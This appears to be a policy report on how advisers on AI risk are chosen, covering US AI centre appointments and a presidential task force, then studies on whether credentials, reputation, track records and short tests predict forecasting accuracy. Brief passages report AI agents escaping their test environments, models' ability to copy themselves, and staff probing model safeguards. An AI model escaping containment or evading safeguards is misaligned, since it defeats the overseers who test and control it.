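The accounts of Burns's departure differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department selected Fall. A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk relayed a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign because the White House had realised that Burns used to work for Anthropic. At the time the administration was in a legal dispute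 with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

The timing makes the Post's account plausible, but the Commerce Department did not mention Anthropic in its statements to Mitchell and MeriTalk. If the account is right, the White House applied an unwritten criterion. Such a director would have an ordinary conflict of interest, because the job includes testing a recent employer's models. Governments usually handle such conflicts by requiring the person to sell shares and stay out of certain decisions, as the UK did with Hogarth. A general ban on people who have worked for AI companies would have excluded several of the UK institute's most senior staff.

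The department said it chose Fall for "the scientific leadership needed" to put the United States first in evaluating frontier models. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had then spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. That is a strong record in managing government science, but it is weaker evidence that Fall could judge what an AI model was likely to do.

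When Fall resigned in July, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The April statement had called Fall the "next Director" and had not mentioned that the job was temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks. In the meantime, the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre.

Raman was still acting head of the centre in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Raman was dean of engineering at Purdue University before NIST (2026), and has done research on atomic force microscopy, biomechanics and electronics manufacturing, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). The Senate confirmed Raman as head of NIST in May, which is more scrutiny than Burns or Fall received, but Raman only took over the AI centre two months later, when Fall left.

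The centre has been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, presumably following an executive order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence", described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Its place in government may be changing too. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a report in The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

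ABC News later reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear that officials might alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. It has stopped publishing its test reports, so outsiders have less evidence for judging its staff.

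The US House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (June 2026) would give the centre a basis in law and require the commerce secretary to appoint a director with the experience and qualifications to give advice and lead it. The draft does not specify which experience counts. It also sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal, so a secretary could still replace a director within days.

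The draft is more specific about technical staff. The secretary could hire up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal rules on appointments and pay, with salaries up to that of the vice president. This would help the centre hire quickly and compete with AI companies for staff. The secretary could also skip the competition that federal jobs normally require, and the draft requires no test or outside review in its place. The draft would authorise $20 million a year, twice the present budget.

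### The Super Intelligence Force

The four serving officials whom President Trump put in charge of the Super Intelligence Force come from law and business, and none is an AI researcher. Clayton, the intelligence director, is a lawyer who used to chair the financial markets regulator. Andrew Ferguson, also a lawyer, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a former Uber executive. Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office after a career in venture capital.

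News reports disagree about who leads the force and who else belongs to it. Fortune names Clayton as leader and the other three as members. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists all four as leaders. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists Clayton and Ferguson as the heads and adds the vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary. These reports all date from 4 October, the day of the announcement, so some of the confusion may come from the announcement itself.

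The president gave no selection criteria beyond the offices these people hold. Members chosen this way can order their own agencies to act on the task force's decisions, which it needs because, as Stan points out, it has no budget or legal powers. Choosing by office can also create conflicts. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The task force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, and a company under investigation may be less frank with a body that Ferguson helps to lead.

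According to Ruberry, the task force's main product will be a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It is due within 120 days, which is 12 February 2027 if counted from the first meeting. Trump said the members would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. He did not list academic researchers, though the president's science advisers will report separately on risks.

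### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulates the membership of US advisory committees, but it applies to only some of the people who advise on AI. It covers committees that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses to obtain advice. Each committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and suited to the committee's work. A committee also needs a charter, and in most cases it must announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its papers available.

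The Act exempts groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, as well as bodies whose work is mainly operational. The AI centre is outside the Act because it is a government office with its own staff. The Super Intelligence Force is probably outside it too, since nearly everyone named as a member is a serving official and part of its job is to coordinate agencies. But if Sacks is a full member and no longer a regular federal employee, the exemption for all-government groups would not apply, and the administration would have to argue that the task force's work is mainly operational.

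The Act covers the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which is writing the report on risks. The president appoints the council's members, mostly from outside government, and the Act requires a balance of views among them. The Act probably does not cover the task force, which will receive the council's advice and decide what to do with it.

"Fairly balanced" is a loose standard, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce it. In 2020 a federal judge enforced it, ruling that a presidential commission on policing broke the Act because all of its members came from law enforcement. An AI council drawn entirely from AI companies might be open to a similar challenge. A council with a fair range of views would not be, even if all its members had forecast badly, because the Act does not mention accuracy.

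## Do credentials, experience and reputation predict accuracy?

Most of the bodies described so far choose people by their qualifications, publications, experience and reputation among other experts. The selectors presumably hope that these predict accuracy. Researchers have tested this, mostly outside AI, and found that qualified people usually judge better than the general public. Among qualified people, though, a longer CV or a bigger reputation only weakly predicts accuracy.

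### Six workshops of life scientists

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether reputation predicts accuracy. In 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for people working in fields such as public health, quarantine and weed ecology. The 123 participants who gave answers ranged from relative novices to specialists with decades of experience. At each workshop, participants first described their training and experience to one another, sometimes in about a minute. They then privately rated themselves and everyone else, from 0 to 10, on how well each would do in a test on the workshop's subject.

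The test had five to ten questions with numerical answers, taken from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases. For each question, participants gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they were that the range contained the truth. They then saw and discussed one another's answers before answering again in private. The researchers scored participants by how far, on average, their best guesses were from the truth.

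Participants agreed closely about who the experts were, with a correlation of 0.85 between people's ratings of themselves and the average rating from their peers. Peer ratings also rose with years of experience, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84 in the six workshops, but they correlated less consistently with publications and degrees. A selector who asks people to name the leading experts may therefore get a consistent answer that mostly reflects seniority.

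The ratings were much worse at predicting test results. The table gives the correlation between peer rating and error in each workshop. A negative number means that the more highly rated people made smaller errors.

| Workshop | People | Questions | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
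| Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

After discussion, five of the six correlations were negative, although one of those was practically zero. None was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large more than one time in 20 if reputation had no link with accuracy. But the groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a useful link. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 in either direction to be significant, and the risk analysis workshop's correlation fell just short. If the true correlation were 0.3, only about a quarter of such groups would show a significant result.

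Data from Burgman and colleagues' six workshops suggest that the link between reputation and accuracy is probably real but weak, and it could be zero. Combining the workshops, with more weight on the larger ones, gives a correlation of about −0.18 after discussion (95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.01), where negative values mean that more highly rated participants were more accurate. With a correlation of that size, a selector who compared two participants at random and chose the more highly rated would get the more accurate one about 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. Burgman and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than these data support, which is that reputation cannot identify the accurate people in a group and that the only way to find them is to test everyone.

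### Publications, nominations and statistical knowledge

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to forecast conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish on one reef. The researchers could score 13 of the questions. Each forecast included a range, which they converted to a common confidence level of 80%, so a well-calibrated person's ranges would contain the true value about 80% of the time.

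The 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who had not, typically by about two questions out of 13. But the researchers found no sign that publishing more improved calibration further, and neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise was clearly linked to accuracy. The gap between published and unpublished participants may be partly due to chance, because the researchers compared people on about ten characteristics, and one or two of that many comparisons may well show a difference by luck.

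The participants also nominated people they considered experts, naming men 85 times and women 37 times. But the women who took part were better calibrated. The typical woman's ranges contained the truth 81% of the time and the typical man's 61%, though the women's ranges were slightly wider. Some of the most accurate participants received no nominations. The nominations may partly reflect how many women work in the field, for which the researchers had no figures. Still, Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, warn that the usual markers of expertise tend to favour older candidates, and often men.

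Statistical skill does seem to help. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, to estimate the probability that each of 25 published findings from the social and behavioural sciences would replicate, meaning that repeating the study would produce a statistically significant result in the same direction. They chose 25 questions partly because their earlier analyses had shown that Brier scores are unstable with fewer than 20. The workshop tests had only five to ten questions, so their scores were probably unstable too. Luck has a large effect on such short tests, which tends to make any link with reputation look weaker than it is.

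Wintle and colleagues did not detect a link between accuracy and education or publications. But scores on a 12-point quiz about statistical concepts correlated at −0.52 with Brier scores after discussion, where a lower Brier score means greater accuracy. Five more correct answers were associated with a Brier score about 0.045 lower, in a group whose Brier scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.24. The correlation is a rough estimate from only 25 people, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.76 to −0.15. The quiz was also well suited to the task, because judging whether a finding will replicate requires looking at sample sizes and effect sizes. A statistics quiz might be less useful for predicting accuracy on other questions, such as how criminals will use a new AI model.

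Some of the benefit may still carry over. Hemming and colleagues argue that good judgement requires an expert to know the subject, adapt that knowledge to new circumstances, and express it, with its limits, in numbers and probabilities. A publication list is mainly evidence of subject knowledge.

Cancer research gives a little support to the EU's requirement of "proven scientific impact". In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 cancer researchers about attempts to repeat six mouse experiments. On average, the researchers gave each attempt a 75% chance of again finding a statistically significant effect, but none of the five attempts with published results found one. Across all forecasts, their average Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

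Researchers with a higher h-index were slightly more accurate. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) But specialists did slightly worse on studies in their own area, and more confident people tended to be less accurate. Women were less accurate than men, the reverse of the result on the reef. Every attempt failed, so the most pessimistic forecasters automatically came top, and it is impossible to tell from any of these comparisons who could distinguish a sound experiment from an unsound one.

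### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known study of expert forecasting concerns politics and economics. Over about 20 years, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts who had, on average, more than 12 years of experience in their specialties (*The peculiar blindness of experts*, 2019). They included political scientists, economists, journalists and intelligence analysts. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and the expert rated the likelihood of each (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). In total the experts gave 82,361 probabilities. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports about 28,000 predictions, which is consistent with counting the three probabilities for each question as one prediction.

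The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. But according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post with scores from Tetlock's book, two other simple rules, which relied on how often each outcome had happened in the recent past, did no better than the weaker experts.

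The experts were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they said had little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book that Tetlock co-wrote.

Gardner and Tetlock write that qualifications and access to classified information did not distinguish the better forecasters from the worse. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that years of experience did not either, and that it made no difference whether the question was in the expert's own field. Fame had a mild negative correlation with accuracy. Tetlock suggests in the first chapter of the original book, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* (2005), that this is because the media prize pundits for tenacity in ideological combat, and tenacious people are slower to admit mistakes. Fame itself may also encourage people to make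 bold claims. Either way, a government that appoints someone because ministers have seen them on television may get a slightly worse forecaster than average.

Thinking style did distinguish the better forecasters. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for two types of thinker, hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs, who know one big thing, apply a favourite theory to many subjects, set aside whatever does not fit, and often call events certain or impossible. Foxes, who know many small things, combine ideas from different sources and use "although" and "however" a lot in their explanations. The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing. The foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes beat the simple rules, but not by much.

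Tetlock's finding that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs is difficult to use in selection. His experts were anonymous volunteers, so they had little reason to disguise how they thought. An applicant for a government panel who knew that the selectors wanted foxes could imitate one by adding caveats to the motivation statement. The two types also overlap, and a panel might want a hedgehog or two, since someone who pursues a single theory for 20 years may notice a danger that others have dismissed.

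### Academics predicting an experiment

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) paid people to do a dull online task under 15 arrangements, such as different rates of pay, and asked academics to predict the average score under each. The researchers could check these predictions without waiting years. The academics' citations, rank, field and experience with similar experiments did not correlate with their accuracy.

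They also asked people who were not academics. The average errors, in points on the task, appear in *SSC Journal Club* (2016), a blog post about an earlier version of the study:

| Forecasters | Average error |
|---|---|
| Professors | 169 |
| PhD students | 171 |
| Undergraduates | 187 |
| MBA students | 198 |
| Online workers | 271 |
| Random guessing | about 416 |

The professors had years more experience than their students, but their error was only two points lower. It was 102 points lower than that of the online workers. The academics were better at estimating how large the effects would be. When DellaVigna and Pope scored people only on whether they had put the 15 arrangements in the right order, the experts as a group did no better than the others.

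### What qualification is worth

Tetlock's experts had a similar advantage over beginners. They easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that Collins says people rarely mention when discussing the book. Gardner and Tetlock think that in political and economic forecasting, extra knowledge stops helping much at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. They write that beyond this level, the value of PhDs, professorships and Nobel Prizes is "disconcertingly close to zero".

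A defender of credentials could object that most of these studies compare qualified people with one another, and so understate the value of qualifications. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. If everyone in a group knows a lot, differences in knowledge are small, and other influences on accuracy, including luck, will outweigh them. Similarly, height matters a great deal in basketball but may only weakly predict which professional players score most, because nearly all of them are tall.

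For a straight-line relationship, the size of the effect is:

Correlation within the group = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation in the whole population, and u is the group's spread in knowledge as a share of the population's. Suppose that knowledge of a subject and accuracy correlate at 0.5 among adults in general, and that the members of a workshop vary a third as much in knowledge. The correlation within the workshop will then be only 0.19, about the same size as the link between reputation and accuracy that Burgman and colleagues' data suggest. Their results are therefore compatible with knowledge being very useful. They report the same problem in two workshops, where everyone had a relevant postgraduate qualification and degrees had almost no correlation with peer ratings.

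The objection is a good reason not to replace experts with members of the public, but a much weaker defence of how selectors choose among experts, because selectors face the same restricted range as the researchers. Someone choosing between two computer science professors needs to know how well publications predict accuracy among professors. Knowing that both would be more accurate than a random member of the public does not help with that choice.

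These studies suggest using credentials as a minimum standard and giving little weight to differences above it. The EU's requirement of a PhD or equivalent experience could work this way. If the UN's reviewers also set a minimum standard and then chose by nationality and gender, they may have lost very little accuracy. They could have lost things these studies did not measure, such as deep knowledge of a particular technique.

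### When experience produces skill

Experience clearly produces excellent judgement in some jobs. Two psychologists with opposite reputations, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, tried to work out which. Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions within seconds. They expected to disagree. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they instead agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition:

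1. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable clues about what will happen.
2. People need an adequate opportunity to learn those clues, which requires practice and good feedback.

Nurses who care for newborn babies meet both conditions, because an infected baby shows early symptoms and the nurse soon finds out whether the suspicion of infection was right. Some of these nurses can recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detect it. When researchers questioned them closely about past cases, they found that the nurses used signs, some of which were not in the medical literature. Weather forecasters also make explicit predictions and learn the outcome within days, and Gardner and Tetlock describe them as one of the best calibrated professions.

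Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein think large historical developments are too complex to predict, so no amount of experience would have helped Tetlock's experts. They give the example that if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been conceived as girls, the 20th century would have been very different in ways nobody can specify.

Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found that experts do well in some professions, such as astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges, and badly in others, such as stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and personnel selectors. The finding about personnel selectors is relevant here because appointing advisers is a form of personnel selection. Kahneman himself once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he knew each candidate and could tell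 how they would perform. Reports from the officer school showed that the assessments barely predicted how candidates performed there, but he remained just as confident when he assessed new ones.

Selectors could meet the second condition better if they recorded their ratings of candidates and later compared them with performance.

### How far AI risk meets the conditions

Kahneman and Klein point out that people can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. They call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Work on AI risk looks like an extreme case of fractionated expertise.

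Some of it meets both conditions fairly well. Staff at an AI safety institute who try to get past a model's safeguards can quickly see whether an attack has worked, and can try many variations. They should get better with practice, although some of what they learn will go out of date when developers change the safeguards. Predicting how the next models will score on an existing test is harder. Past scores may reveal a trend, and the result is known within months, but a forecaster gets far fewer chances to learn than a nurse.

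Many of the questions governments want answered meet neither condition well. The AI Security Institute's staff, for example, get very little feedback on their judgement that models would probably fail to copy themselves outside simplified tests. The effects of AI on jobs, elections or relations between countries take years to appear, and even then people disagree about what caused them. These questions resemble the ones Tetlock asked. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that when he asked people to forecast events five years ahead, it was very hard for anyone to do much better than chance, and those who did were no better than simple extrapolation.

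Loss of control is harder still. Researchers can study some cases of AI agents escaping from test environments, but nobody has watched a series of large-scale failures and learned which early signs mattered. Long experience may even mislead, because someone who has worked in machine learning for 20 years spent most of that time on systems far weaker than today's, and the patterns they learned may no longer hold. Selectors cannot rely on how sure a candidate sounds either. Kahneman and Klein warn that people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor.

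Specialists are still useful on such questions. Kahneman and Klein treat the ability to recognise a new and strange situation as a sign of real expertise, and a researcher who has tested dozens of models is more likely than an outsider to notice when one behaves oddly. But years of testing models are not good evidence that someone can predict what that behaviour will lead to in five years.

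## Do past forecasts and short tests predict accuracy?

If CVs reveal little about which of two qualified people has better judgement, a selector could check how accurate their past forecasts were or give them both a short test. Researchers have studied both methods, mostly with volunteers who forecast world politics. Past accuracy predicts later accuracy far better than a degree does. Short tests also predict accuracy surprisingly well, at least among people who vary widely in ability.

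### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years.

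The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. They needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. In the first year, 2,246 people took part. They estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could change their estimates until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

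After the first year, the researchers picked the five best performers from each of 12 experimental groups, roughly the top 2% overall. They called these 60 people superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12 for the second year. If the 60 had only been lucky, they would have done no better than anyone else on the new questions.

They did much better. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. The scores are half the published ones, to match the scale on which always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

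| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Working alone, with training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Ordinary teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Ordinary teams, with training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, when a warning is most useful, the superforecasters' score was 46% lower than that of untrained people working alone and 38% lower than that of trained ordinary teams.

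### Regression to the mean

People who come top of a long list have usually been lucky as well as good. Their luck doesn't carry over, so they tend to score closer to the average next time, even if their ability has not changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If scores in both years follow a bell curve, its size depends on how closely the two years' scores are correlated:

Expected advantage next year = correlation × advantage this year

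*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the top 2% of forecasters in one year are about 2.4 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.65, they would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average the next year, losing about a third of their lead. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports weaker correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between leaderboard ranks in successive years, which would mean the top 2% lose more than half their lead.

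Mellers and colleagues found no evidence that the superforecasters, as a group, regressed to the mean in the second year. Some individuals did fall back, but Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. With a correlation of 0.65 between years, only about 27% of one year's top 2% would be in the top 2% again. Unless the project made it easier to keep the title than to win it, something besides the superforecasters' original ability was keeping their scores up.

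### Selection, training and teams

The likely explanation is how the project treated the superforecasters after choosing them. It assigned most ordinary forecasters to training and teams at random, so comparing those groups shows the effect of training and teamwork without selection. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

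In the middle two weeks of a question, people with training scored 8% lower than untrained people working alone. People in teams scored 18% lower, and people with both scored 28% lower. The superforecasters scored another 32% below the trained teams.

Choosing the best people accounts for only part of that last 32%. Mellers and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Besides being selected, the superforecasters had unusually able teammates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions instead of 61. None of the top performers worked alone, so there is no equally good group to compare them with.

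The correlations between years give a rough idea of what selection alone would achieve. A government that appointed the top 2% of forecasters in a tournament, and gave them no special treatment, could expect them to keep about two-fifths to two-thirds of their measured lead, which would still be a large advantage.

The project's most impressive figures measure the accuracy of combined forecasts. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project's combined forecast beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. The researchers merged many people's forecasts, gave more weight to recent ones and to forecasters who had better records or put in more effort, and adjusted the result for overconfidence or underconfidence. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show how much better a well-chosen individual would be.

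### Which signs of talent work best

Selectors often have to choose before any candidate has a forecasting record. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied what predicts accuracy at that point and what past scores add later. They used two tournaments on world events. In 2018, 326 active volunteers forecast on 188 questions, and in 2019, 547 paid online workers forecast on 398. Both groups first took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge.

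The test results, together with age, gender and education, accounted for 14% of the differences between people's accuracy in the first tournament and 11% in the second. Intelligence, measured with tasks such as completing a series of numbers, was the most consistent predictor. Education helped predict accuracy among the volunteers but not among the paid workers, few of whom had a degree.

Past performance became more informative than all of these once 20 questions had resolved. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person had made, which partly reflected how often they updated, was at first the most useful part of the record. After about 40 questions, accuracy became more useful. The paid workers had to make a set number of forecasts each week, so effort varied less, and accuracy was the best guide from the start.

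Atanasov and Himmelstein compared a wider range of signs of accuracy in 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who worked alone. They split each person's questions randomly into two halves. For signs that depend on the forecasts themselves, they measured the sign on one half and accuracy on the other. In the table, a positive correlation means that people who scored higher on a sign tended to be more accurate. The last column shows how often the person with the better result on a sign would be the more accurate of two people, assuming that both the sign and accuracy follow a bell curve.

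| Sign | Correlation with accuracy | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 | 77% |
| Closeness to the group's forecasts | 0.60 | 70% |
| Making small changes when updating | 0.45 | 65% |
| Updating often | 0.32 | 60% |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | 59% |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 | 53% |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0.10 | 53% |
| Advanced degree | about 0 | 50% |
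| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 50% |

The two signs at the bottom are the easiest to find in an application. Everyone in the project already had a first degree, so the result for advanced degrees fits the earlier evidence that credentials stop helping above a minimum standard.

The best forecasters stood out more for discrimination than for calibration. Most people in the project were reasonably well calibrated, but fewer could tell which events would happen and which would not. A selector who checks only for overconfidence would therefore miss much of what makes a good forecaster.

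### Correcting for timing and difficulty

Raw Brier scores favour people who forecast late, as Schuler and colleagues pointed out, and the effect can be large. In the Good Judgment Project's second year, untrained people working alone scored 0.130 in the last week of a question, almost the same as superforecasters scored in the first week.

Difficulty matters just as much when people choose their own questions. One question in 2011 asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without a death. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report that the trained teams did worse on this question than untrained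 people working alone, scoring 0.72 against 0.66 on the halved scale. A forecaster who skipped the question would have had a better average than an equally good one who answered it.

The simplest correction for difficulty is to compare people only with others who answered the same question:

Standardised score = (person's Brier score − average Brier score on the question) ÷ standard deviation of scores on the question

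This does not correct for timing. Himmelstein and colleagues compared it with two methods that do. One adjusts each forecast for how long the question still had to run. The other, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates each person's ability together with each question's difficulty, how much easier the question gets over time, and how well it separates good forecasters from bad ones.

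After 80 questions in the first tournament, a model that used simple standardised scores, the test results and other information accounted for 34% of the variation in people's accuracy on later questions. Adjusting for time raised this to 41%, and item response theory raised it to 57%. After 200 questions in the second tournament, the figures were 41%, 48% and 53%.

But the time adjustment predicted performance on further questions about as accurately as item response theory, which can take an hour to compute. A government would need to correct for timing and difficulty, but fairly simple statistics would probably be enough.

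### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Building a useful record of forecasts takes months. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions.

Some of the tasks the researchers tried are common in intelligence tests, such as completing patterns of shapes or series of numbers. Others are closer to forecasting. One tests whether people revise a probability by the right amount after receiving new evidence. Another checks for "denominator neglect", the tendency to prefer nine chances in 100 to one chance in ten because nine is more than one. Sensitivity to how common events are, and skill at revising probabilities, helped predict accuracy even after the researchers accounted for general intelligence.

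*Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, reports a study in which 1,194 people took part in seven weekly rounds of forecasting. The questions asked about quantities such as prices, and covered finance, politics, technology and energy. For each question, participants gave five increasing values to show how likely they thought different outcomes were.

The test's developers report that the whole test, including its forecasting questions, explains 75% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. The full set of reasoning tasks, without any forecasts, has a correlation of about 0.67 with accuracy and explains 45% of the variance.

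The researchers registered a plan in advance to use forecasts from rounds 2, 4 and 6 to predict accuracy in rounds 1 and 7. This checks the test against separate forecasts by the same people, so it does not establish that the 75% would hold for a new group.

There is better evidence of that kind for the reasoning tasks. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used a pilot study of 170 people recruited on Facebook to work out how to score the tasks. When they applied the same scoring to the 1,194 people in the main study, the scores still had a correlation of about 0.67 with forecasting accuracy. The people were new, but many of the forecasting questions were repeated from the pilot with later dates.

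The developers also found that the top 20% of test takers forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters, and that two-thirds of those superforecasters scored in the top quarter on the test. That is a good result, but a selector who considered only the top quarter would have rejected the other third.

A panel's applicants would probably vary much less in ability than the 1,194 people in the study, so the test would predict accuracy less well because of the restriction of range described in the previous section. If the applicants varied a third as much, the share of variance explained would fall from 75% to 25%, which is a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation for the reasoning tasks would fall from 0.67 to 0.29. This may be why reasoning tests had a correlation of only 0.27 in the Good Judgment Project, whose members were already above average in intelligence and political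 knowledge (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). Even so, a correlation of 0.5 would be much higher than any that researchers have found for reputation or publications.

The hour also does not include the wait for the forecasting questions to resolve. In the main study, they resolved about a month after the last round, so a selector could not get the full score on the day of the test.

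### Adaptive tests

Merkle and colleagues also looked for ways to shorten the reasoning tasks, which took about 103 minutes in full. An adaptive test chooses each task according to how the person has done so far:

1. Everyone starts with the task that reveals most about an average person.
2. A computer estimates the person's ability from all the tasks completed so far.
3. It picks the remaining task that would reveal most about someone of that ability, and repeats the process.

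The researchers simulated this with data from 146 people in the pilot who had completed every task. The first task alone, on denominator neglect, had a correlation of more than 0.5 with forecasting accuracy, and adding tasks stopped raising the correlation after about an hour. The computer chose the tasks in much the same order for everyone, so a fixed list might do nearly as well. In the pilot, one such list took 17 minutes and had a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.70 for the full set.

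The tasks' main weakness for choosing advisers is that most of them reveal more about people of low ability than people of high ability. So they are better for ruling out a poor forecaster than for picking the best from a shortlist of professors.

### Scoring people against other people's forecasts

Organisers can also score forecasts before the outcome is known. In proxy scoring, they compare each person's forecast with the group's combined forecast. If the combined forecast is 30% and a candidate's is 50%, the candidate's score is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, and lower scores are better. This works because a group's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts.

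In Atanasov and Himmelstein's comparison, the closeness of a person's forecasts to the group's had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy, second only to past accuracy. The correlation was still 0.52 when they used only each person's first forecast on a question. In a smaller study they describe, 175 people forecast 11 events. The correlation was about 0.44 on questions not used for the scoring, and the method was slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than good ones.

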